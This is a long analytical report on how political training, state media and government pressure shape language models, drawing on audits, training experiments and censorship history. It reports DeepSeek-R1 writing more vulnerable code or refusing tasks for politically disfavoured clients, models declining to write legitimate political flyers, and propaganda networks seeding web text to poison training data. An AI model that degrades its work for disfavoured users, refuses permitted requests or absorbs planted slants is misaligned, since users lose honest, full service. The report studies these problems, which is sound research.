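Partisan training clearly changes what a model says about the trained subjects, and often about other subjects too. It is much less certain whether the training also changes how the model carries out tasks. Rozado, Chen and Graham all measured answers to questions. None of them compared how a partisan copy and the original model write software or shortlist job applicants. For a chatbot, the distinction between answers and tasks is partly artificial, since advising a diabetic is both. It matters more for models that act on a user's behalf. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, which is a reason not to assume that a model's actions follow its stated views.

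The closest evidence comes from a model whose political training outsiders can't inspect. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the system prompt's description of the client, which might be a hospital, a bank based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 requests.

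When the prompt mentioned no client, 19% of the programs contained security vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, the company repeatedly asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

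Refusals are clearer evidence that a model's actions have changed. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. The model often planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught its model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that the worse code comes from emergent misalignment: training the model to follow the Party's line may have attached negative associations to words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected unrelated work. The company says it lacks the information to confirm this.

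Chance could account for part of the headline result. The model wrote 250 programs for each description of the client, so the comparison is between about 48 vulnerable programs and 68. If the programs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four such gaps. But chance wouldn't explain why the words that stood out were ones the Chinese government objects to. An AI judge also assessed the code, and in a check of 85 programs it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable ones. Its mistakes would matter most if they were more common for some clients than for others.

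The Tibet prompt also changed both the type of client and its location. CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate for an industrial control system with no location, so the type of client may have contributed to the rise. The model may also do worse work for any client it associates with controversy, whether or not the Chinese government objects to that client. Results for the Islamic State, which was on CrowdStrike's list, would help test this, but the published account doesn't report them separately. Associations from ordinary pre-training text could also be responsible. A smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers often showed the same biases more strongly, which suggests R1's answers passed them on, although Llama's own pre-training may have played a part.

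A copy of DeepSeek-R1 with the political restrictions removed has existed since early 2025, and repeating the 50 tasks with it would be a useful check. If the gap between clients disappeared, the political training would be the likely cause.

### Removing political restrictions from DeepSeek-R1

The American search company Perplexity made *R1 1776* by fine-tuning the published weights of DeepSeek-R1. Its stated aim was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, and the model's name refers to the year of American independence. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 topics censored in China, and Perplexity trained the model on factual answers to 40,000 questions about them.

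Perplexity then tested both versions on 1,000 sensitive questions, with people and AI models judging the answers. The original version censored its answers to about 85% of the questions, and the retrained version censored none. General ability hardly changed. The two versions scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on three of four standard tests. The score on the fourth, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from about 81% to 80%.

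These figures show that another company can reverse a restriction without the original developer's help, at least for refusals. They come from Perplexity's own test, which checked for evasive or sanitised answers but not for a slant on other subjects. Perplexity also chose the new answers and so decided how the model would describe 300 contested topics, which made removing the restriction a kind of installing values too. It used 40 times as many examples as Chen and colleagues had used to install a slant, although it had far more topics to cover.

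Retraining apparently suppressed the old restrictions without erasing them. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that refusals returned when a smaller R1 1776 model was compressed to save computing power, and that Perplexity's live service had the same problem until the company fixed it in April 2025.

### Drift and resistance

A model's weights don't change on their own, so an installed outlook stays in place until somebody trains or alters the model again. Whether it survives that depends on how firmly the earlier training established it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that the effects of later training are generally lost first. It calls this property elasticity, comparing a language model to a spring that post-training stretches away from what it learned in pre-training and that moves back when disturbed further.

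In this argument, a model is a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the less space a computer needs to store it, so compression measures how well the model has learned a data set. The theory predicts that when further training disturbs the model, its compression of each data set changes in inverse proportion to that data set's size. If a model learned from a million documents in pre-training and a thousand in post-training, the disturbance would affect what it learned from the thousand about a thousand times as strongly. The paper's experiments support the general pattern, and the effect grew with model size and the amount of pre-training data.

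According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models resist new values at first because far more pre-training data pulls the other way. They also rebound, meaning that a model with more post-training behaves better at first but deteriorates faster when trained in the opposite direction. If that holds for politics, adding more examples would not be enough for a party to make its doctrine permanent or for a developer to make a model permanently neutral.

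It isn't clear how far these results apply to political outlooks. Elasticity research has mainly dealt with alignment in general and hasn't followed models through every stage of development. The partisan experiments stopped once the model had changed sides, so they didn't test whether RightWingGPT would keep its politics after further training on, say, cookery questions or customer service. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, political stances mostly survived the later training on ratings, which is some indirect evidence that they can last.

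There is also evidence that a model can behave neutrally and still keep political tendencies. Tam concludes in *The Neutral Mask* that post-training provides only shallow alignment and leaves a partisan structure intact. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) looks for that structure in a model's activations, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one random tweet from each party, a single direction in one layer would rank the two correctly about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing this direction while the model was writing shifted its output systematically.

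An operator could therefore bring out a partisan lean without retraining. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that adjusting selected parts of a model as it ran moved its answers towards a chosen ideology in several languages.

The partisan experiments also found resistance to new values, but more to right-leaning values than to left-leaning ones. Chen and colleagues' small Llama model started out roughly neutral on immigration. Training it on a hundred left-leaning answers about gender moved its immigration score to about −0.7, while a hundred right-leaning ones barely changed it. More right-leaning data did move it to the right, but slowly. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning copy kept about half its shift and still differed from the original in all ten subject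 areas compared. The right-leaning copy differed in only two.

Both models seem to have been easier to push to the left than to the right in these conditions. Yet right-leaning training produced some of the largest shifts in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, because models that start on the left have further to move. A government whose doctrine is far from a model's existing views may just need more training examples, which is a small obstacle at a few dollars per thousand. If the government has authority over the developer, it also doesn't need the result to survive every later change, because it can order the same training for each new version.

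## State media in training data

A government that controls its country's press can influence language models it neither builds nor regulates. Suppose Norland's ministry of information orders every newspaper to print the ministry's account of the shooting at Vell and bans all other accounts. A developer abroad later collects Norlandic text from the web, and most of what it finds about the shooting repeats the ministry's account. A model trained on that text will tend to repeat it too, especially when asked in Norlandic.

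Waight and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in six studies published together in *Nature* in May 2026. Five deal with China and one compares 37 other countries. The researchers point out that censorship isn't the only reason state text is so common online. State outlets are publicly funded, and their articles are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and some, such as the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work.

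### From Chinese newspapers into models

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched for state text in CulturaX, a public collection of cleaned web pages. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use to train models. They compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with two sets of articles, which they call state-coordinated media. The first set was about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and the second was about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

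A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents that only just passed it. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

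The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, and gave five commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is more likely to reflect memorisation than official language being easier to guess, because in CulturaX the openings of the official phrases had more possible endings than the openings of the ordinary ones.

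### The training experiment

These two studies are descriptive and don't show that the text changes a model's answers. The third study is an experiment, the only one of the six in which the researchers controlled the training data. They continued pre-training copies of Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on unscripted articles in state-controlled newspapers, on similar topics and from the same years. They trained a third copy on other Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same post-training, mostly in English.

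Waight and colleagues asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was more favourable in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model called China autocratic, while the copy trained on 64,000 articles called it a democratic country that reflects "people's democracy".

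The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, which censorship has also shaped, and some comes from the scripting. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over most to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and less to English.

The choice of Llama 2 limits what the experiment can show about today's commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on very little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles made up an unusually large share of its Chinese data. Commercial models are trained on far more Chinese text, including criticism of the government. The state articles also came last in Llama 2's training, and the most recent training data tends to influence a model most. Translating the post-training data into Chinese shrank the effect. The newer Llama 3.1 8B showed the same overall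 pattern, so it isn't peculiar to one model, but the 80% figure is weak evidence of how far state media has influenced ChatGPT.

### Asking the same question in two languages

If Chinese state text has influenced commercial models, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that raters couldn't tell which language each came from. For questions about China, nine research assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

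When AI models judged the answers, the Chinese answer won 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that real people had typed into a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These comparisons show that the language of the question changes the answer, but not why. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China for reasons unrelated to the state. The sixth study addresses this by comparing 37 countries with different levels of press freedom. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so other countries' presses contribute little text in that language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power, relative to their answers in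 English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the local answers were slightly less favourable.

This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways. It is more convincing because the pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, and it mostly persisted when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison. Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

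Direct control over a developer still seems to matter more than control over the press. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of prompts. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that models refused political questions more often in Chinese than in English, but that this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models.

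### Do newer models behave the same way?

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* finds that every commercial model tested still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable answers in local languages where the press is less free.

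Newer models also completed more of the state phrases, but part of the increase may come from changes in method that *Memorization Evidence* describes. The newer models could write longer completions and were told to continue the text without commentary. The audits also excluded questions that a model refused to answer, whereas the original studies had kept them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the Chinese-English comparison.

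The gap between languages can mislead when a model favours the Chinese government in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won only 59% of comparisons with its English ones, a result that a nearly neutral model could also produce. The gap was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable to the Chinese government. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and by that measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

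### Publishing text for AI models to read

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found was unintentional. China scripts its newspapers to persuade Chinese readers, and AI developers happened to collect the articles as training data. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect governments to try.

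Some think Russia is already trying to influence AI models by publishing propaganda online. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Hardly any of the material is original, and The Decoder reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of AI models, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Low traffic alone is weak evidence of that intent, because the network may just be bad at attracting readers.

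Seeded text can reach a chatbot's answers if a developer collects it for training, which affects the model's weights, or if the chatbot finds it through a web search while answering, which leaves them unchanged.

DFRLab found pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, along with signs that models had absorbed them. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July that chatbots such as Gemini had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including its claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

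The main evidence against LLM grooming comes from *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small audit in which Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute such citations to data voids, subjects on which credible sources have published so little that a search finds mostly propaganda.

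The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 5% and a third. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network had spread, and reliable outlets may never have covered some of them. The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist could look for data voids and fill them. Neither test shows that seeded articles changed a model's weights, because all the chatbots in Alyukov's audit could search the web, and NewsGuard described the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" (quoted in Meduza, 2025). The Llama experiment remains the better evidence that state text can change weights, if enough of it gets into the training data.

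That is easiest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, another collection of web pages used for training. These articles make up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data. A government that wanted to influence answers in English would have to compete with far more text.

Developers can try to filter out state text, but a blocklist of sites catches only some of it. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked results because the narratives also appeared on mainstream sites. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, removed sites under EU sanctions and also filtered Russian text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views.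 Filtering by topic catches more, but it requires the developer to decide which political subjects a government has distorted.

### American models that won't criticise some leaders

In August 2026, Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), written for *Fortune*, reported the *Nature* paper together with a separate finding that American models often decline to criticise authoritarian leaders. On the same day, the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributed "Chinese-style censorship" to training data and safety mechanisms. The entry names no study, but its description matches the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published in July. The Board rules on Meta's content decisions and is independent of the company, although Meta funds it through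 a trust.

In March 2026 the Board asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) punish criticism of the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) don't. All the requests were in English and came from an address in Australia, where such material is legal. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others.

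Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused 59% of requests about restrictive countries and 16% of the rest. It wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries and none of the rest. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group. The Board's figures for some other models conflict. For example, it writes that Gemini 3 Flash never refused, but one of its tables shows the model refusing a quarter of requests about Taiwan.

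The Board says it can't determine the cause, so the OECD entry goes further than the study. Several results fit poorly with the idea that the models had absorbed state propaganda. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether to support the authorities in a restrictive country, it answered no, usually citing human rights. When models advised against protesting in these countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the freer countries. Models' explanations don't reliably show why they answered as they did, but these suggest caution about users' safety more than sympathy for the government.

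Laws against criticism can't be the whole explanation either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech, but only 7.5% of those about the other four free countries. The Board suspects that training data explains some of the weaker differences and that post-training more likely explains the consistent ones. If so, a foreign government's speech laws could affect what an American model will write in Australia without that government asking for anything, because the model's developer trained it to avoid risk.

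## How states censored search engines and social media

Long before chatbots existed, governments learned to control online speech through the private companies that decided what users could find. They set the terms on which search engines and social media platforms could operate. China's system is the largest and the best studied.

### Making the company responsible

The Chinese government leaves most online censorship to companies. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* describes this as delegated enforcement. Companies monitor their own services and remove content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that some websites employed up to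 1,000 censors each.

The law gives these censors little guidance. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cites bans on information that "harms the interest of the nation" or disturbs social order. A company can't tell from such phrases whether a complaint about food prices is legal. It has to guess what an official would object to, and it faces a penalty if it lets too much through.

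This one-sided penalty gives companies a reason to remove more than the law requires. Suppose Norland bans posts that "damage public confidence" and fines a platform $1,000 for each one it leaves online. If a typical post earns the platform one cent from advertising, leaving it up is profitable only if the chance of a fine is below 1 in 100,000. The platform would therefore delete many legal posts to avoid a few fines. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship. The main limit on it is that platforms lose users if they delete too much.

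The vagueness of the government's requirements may be partly deliberate. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) interviewed people involved in Chinese censorship and found much uncertainty about what the government required, especially at small sites with few official connections. They think some of this uncertainty comes from letting companies compete to develop censorship technology. But they also suggest that it can serve as a means of control, because people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden.

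### Google in China

Google had to decide whether to accept these terms. Since 2000 it had served Chinese users from computers abroad, and Chinese internet providers filtered the traffic. In Schrage (2006), *Testimony of Google Inc*, vice president Elliot Schrage told Congress that Google.com was unreachable from China about 10% of the time and that its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's market share had grown from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30%.

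To fix this, Google had to put servers in China, which required a licence. As a condition of the licence, it had to remove links to illegal content. Google agreed, and launched the censored site Google.cn in January 2006. Schrage argued that a fast, censored service would give Chinese users more information overall than a slow one that the network filtered anyway. Google estimated that fewer than 2% of searches would lose any results. The loss looks small by that measure because most searches are about things like weather, games or local businesses, but the 2% included the political searches that the government cared about.

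Google also set some limits of its own. It kept Gmail and its blogging service out of China, where the authorities could have demanded users' data, and it left the unfiltered Chinese version of Google.com running. When it removed results from a page, it added a notice telling the user. The Internet Governance Project adds that some sensitive keywords returned no results.

At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2006, Congressman Jim Leach asked how Google knew what to block. Google's Elliot Schrage didn't have the licence with him, but understood that it referred to the relevant laws without listing banned content. Google had therefore compiled its own blocklist by running searches on a computer in China to see which foreign results failed to get through, and by looking at what other search services left out. Leach called this "using your technology to learn how to censor."

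Four years later, Google announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that it would stop censoring its results. It reported that a cyberattack from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It also cited surveillance it had uncovered and new limits on online speech. Google hoped to negotiate an unfiltered service, but Chinese officials told it that self-censorship was, in Google's words, "a non-negotiable legal requirement." In March 2010 it began redirecting users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, which the Chinese government could block at any time.

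Google later considered returning to China with a censored search engine called Project Dragonfly. The news site The Intercept revealed the project in 2018, and Google planned to release the search engine first as an Android app, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google has abandoned Project Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China* (2019). ITPro's *Google’s secret Project Dragonfly finally 'terminated'* lists human rights, democracy and peaceful protest among the topics the search engine would have censored, and describes heavy criticism from inside and outside the company. A Google executive told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that the company had ended the project, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019).

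A foreign company can refuse to censor only by giving up the market, and its refusal may not help users much. Schrage told the House hearing that if American companies jointly rejected the restrictions, their main Chinese competitor would gladly offer to comply. A company based in China has no comparable option, because its staff, its offices and most of its customers are there.

### What Chinese censors removed

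King and his colleagues tested whether Chinese censors mainly target criticism of the government or posts that could help people act together outside its control. They wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors had read them, and then checked repeatedly to see which ones had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from dissidents to a popular video game. Censors deleted about 13% of them. The researchers also timed the deletions for three later news stories and found that most came within 24 hours.

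Online discussion tends to come in bursts, so King and colleagues identified 87 surges and traced each to an event. They compared the share of posts deleted during each surge with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. The share was 27 percentage points higher on average during surges about events with potential for collective action, such as protests in Inner Mongolia or the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei. It was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news.

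Censors were about as likely to remove posts that praised the government as posts that attacked it. In discussions of three collective-action events, they removed about 80% of both kinds. In discussions of three policy topics, including the one-child policy and corruption, they removed about 10% of both. A post that accused the officials of a named city of greed and immorality stayed online. But censors deleted many posts repeating a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The rumour was not political, but it had sent crowds to the shops after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Pornography and criticism of the censors themselves were exceptions to the general pattern, and censors consistently removed both.

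This study could count only posts that had appeared online, but many websites review some posts before publishing them. So in 2013 the same researchers ran an experiment. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and wrote 1,200 unique posts about events in the news. They randomly assigned each account either to praise the government over a protest or similar collective-action event and criticise it over a policy, or to do the reverse. Writing about a collective-action event made censorship 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, depending on the event. Criticising the government had no consistent effect on whether a post was censored.

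In the experiment, two-thirds of the sites automatically held back at least some posts, apparently by searching for keywords. They held back 40% of all the posts the researchers submitted, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were stopped before publication. King and colleagues found that this automatic review did little to pick out collective action and caught slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it. Human censors read the posts afterwards and were more precise. The researchers also set up their own social media site in China, closed to the public, and asked their software supplier's support staff how to comply with the rules. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, which implies 50,000 to 75,000 censors across all companies.

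Government-run sites held back more posts than private ones did, which King and colleagues attribute to incentives. A government employee who lets a dangerous post through can lose their job immediately, whereas a private site wants as much traffic as possible, and the authorities rarely close one. The amount of over-removal therefore depends on who bears the penalty and what they would lose by deleting too much.

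The government may tolerate criticism because the leadership can use complaints to identify corrupt or incompetent local officials and replace them before anger spreads. But the evidence for this tolerance is more than a decade old, and the experiment covered only four collective-action events. Roberts told the commission in 2017 that President Xi Jinping had since expanded and tightened the censorship laws. The studies also couldn't measure what people were too afraid to write.

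### Fear, friction and flooding

Deleting posts is only one way to keep people from information. In her testimony, Roberts divides Chinese censorship into three kinds.

Censorship through fear means threatening or punishing people so that they censor themselves. China uses it mainly against journalists, activists, academics and people with many followers online. It rarely punishes ordinary users for what they write.

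Friction makes information harder to reach without blocking it completely. Roberts compares it to a tax, because reaching the information takes extra time or money. The best-known example is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites. Anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through another country, but surveys she cites found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents did. Many of the others said they had no reason to or that it was too much trouble, and very few said they were afraid. Deleted posts, filtered keywords, and attacks that overload a website until it won't load also create friction. Tech Policy Press' *how cyberattacks became a censorship tool* documents these attacks in Venezuela.

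Flooding means publishing so much other material that people miss the information or lose interest in it. Roberts and her colleagues estimate that Chinese government workers, writing under false names, post about 448 million social media comments a year. Most of these cheer for the government or change the subject, and they appear mainly during crises. The scripted newspaper articles described in the previous section serve a similar purpose.

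An advantage of friction and flooding is that people may not notice them. Only about half of urban internet users in one of Roberts's surveys knew that the Great Firewall existed. Obvious censorship can backfire. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, people downloaded VPNs (millions of them, Roberts and a co-author believe), which also gave them access to Twitter and other long-blocked sites. *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) argues that authoritarian governments have adapted their methods so that people notice censorship less. By that logic, the notice on Google.cn worked against the government, because users who saw it knew there was something to look for.

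In an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts points out that the order in which a service lists its results can also create friction. Russia influenced that order without deleting anything. A 2016 law makes large news aggregators, which collect headlines from many outlets, responsible for the truth of what they display, but exempts them when they reproduce material from media registered with the Russian state. The main target was Yandex News, whose top five headlines appeared on the home page of Russia's leading search engine. Yandex responded by limiting its rankings to registered outlets.

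The law made unregistered outlets a legal risk for Yandex and registered ones safe, and the company adjusted its ranking accordingly, though the law didn't order it to favour anyone. Readers could still find the excluded outlets' articles online if they knew to look. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex News, accused the company of hiding the war from at least 30 million people who used its home page.

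### Government pressure on companies in the United States

American officials have much less power over what platforms publish. The First Amendment restricts government censorship, and Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. An official who wants a post removed usually has to ask the platform, and the legal question is when a request becomes coercion. The Supreme Court heard two cases on this question in 2024.

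*NRA v. Vullo* arose after a 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, when New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights. According to the association, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power over a company to punish or suppress the group's speech. The Court relied on a 1963 case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, about a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and hinted at prosecution.

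In the second case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. A lower court found that some of the officials had probably coerced the platforms or taken too large a part in their decisions. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court threw out an order against the officials because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case. They hadn't shown that particular restrictions on their posts resulted from government pressure. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such content and had begun restricting some of it before the officials contacted them. The Court didn't decide whether the officials had broken the law. The dissenting justices thought that at least one user had standing and that the pressure on Facebook was unconstitutional.

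Coercion is therefore illegal, but the people whose speech disappears may be unable to prove it. The association could point to a particular regulator, a particular threat and companies that then cut ties with it, whereas a social media user sees only that a post has gone. Such pressure is a milder form of delegated enforcement, in which the company can refuse and challenge the government in court, although it may prefer to stay on good terms with officials.

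### From platforms to language models

Delegated enforcement applies to language models without much change. A government can make a developer liable for a model's answers, leave the rule vague and let the company work out what to restrict, as Google did with its computer in China. The developer has the same reason to restrict too much, and perhaps a stronger one. Liu and colleagues point out that a government that tolerates some criticism learns what people are unhappy about. A developer doesn't get that benefit and still risks a penalty, so it may find it easier to refuse political requests broadly than to reproduce the government's finer distinctions. They test this prediction on ten models, and also test whether the models treat collective action differently from criticism.

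Chinese platforms could correct their keyword filters because people read the posts, usually within a day. A chatbot answers in seconds, and no company could have staff read every reply before the user sees it, so any judgement about the answer has to come from the model itself or from an automatic filter.

The largest difference is that a platform handles text other people wrote, while a model composes the answer itself. Censors can delete a post about the shooting at Vell, but they can't easily rewrite it in its author's name. A model can give the official account in fluent prose, directly to the person who asked. On a platform, the government has to delete posts to hide one account and flood the platform with others to spread its own, whereas a single slanted answer from a model does both. A search engine at least shows a page of competing sources, even if their order is biased.

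Restrictions on models also reach further into private life. Liu and colleagues note that platform censorship governs what people publish, whereas a model's restrictions govern what it will help them do. A chatbot may refuse to translate a leaflet or draft a letter to neighbours before the user has published anything.

Censorship is harder to measure in an AI model than on social media. King and his colleagues could count deleted posts because each had existed before it was removed, and Chinese sites often left a message in its place. Normally only the user who asked sees a model's answer, and no message marks what a slanted answer leaves out. Researchers therefore have to ask the questions themselves. They can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, while King's team had to write every test post by hand and make each one different. But the researchers' questions may not resemble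 what real users ask.

An American user who suspected that official pressure had slanted a model's answer would find this even harder to prove than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* did, and they lost because they could not show that such pressure had caused their injuries. Training data, human raters or the developer's own caution could have produced the same words.

Earlier censorship mostly applied within one country. China's firewall affected people in China, and Google's filters applied only to Google.cn, so the company could end them by redirecting that site. Restrictions in a model's downloadable weights apply in any country where people run the model.

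## China's rules on core socialist values, and how models respond to them

China has companies enforce its content rules, and it extended this practice to AI models on 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to assess the model and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. A national standard now details the assessment, including how many questions the company should ask the model and what share of the answers must be acceptable.

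### The Interim Measures and the filing system

Article 4 of the Measures requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, freedom and patriotism. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu quote the accompanying bans on inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the nation's image, and "inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability."

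Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch. That description is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

The draft of April 2023 was stricter than the final rules. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, it required a government safety review of every model and included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version dropped the fines and limited the review to services for the public. It also requires companies to take effective measures against banned content, whereas under the draft they were expected to prevent it in every case.

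The government presents the Measures as a way to develop the technology safely. An official question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, quotes Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo to promote artificial general intelligence, encourage innovation and guard against risks. It lists false information, privacy violations, poor data security and discrimination among the problems generative AI has caused. The Measures are also meant to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Many governments regulate AI for similar reasons, but concerns about privacy or discrimination don't explain why a chatbot should uphold socialist values, so the main justifications for that requirement are national security and the public interest.

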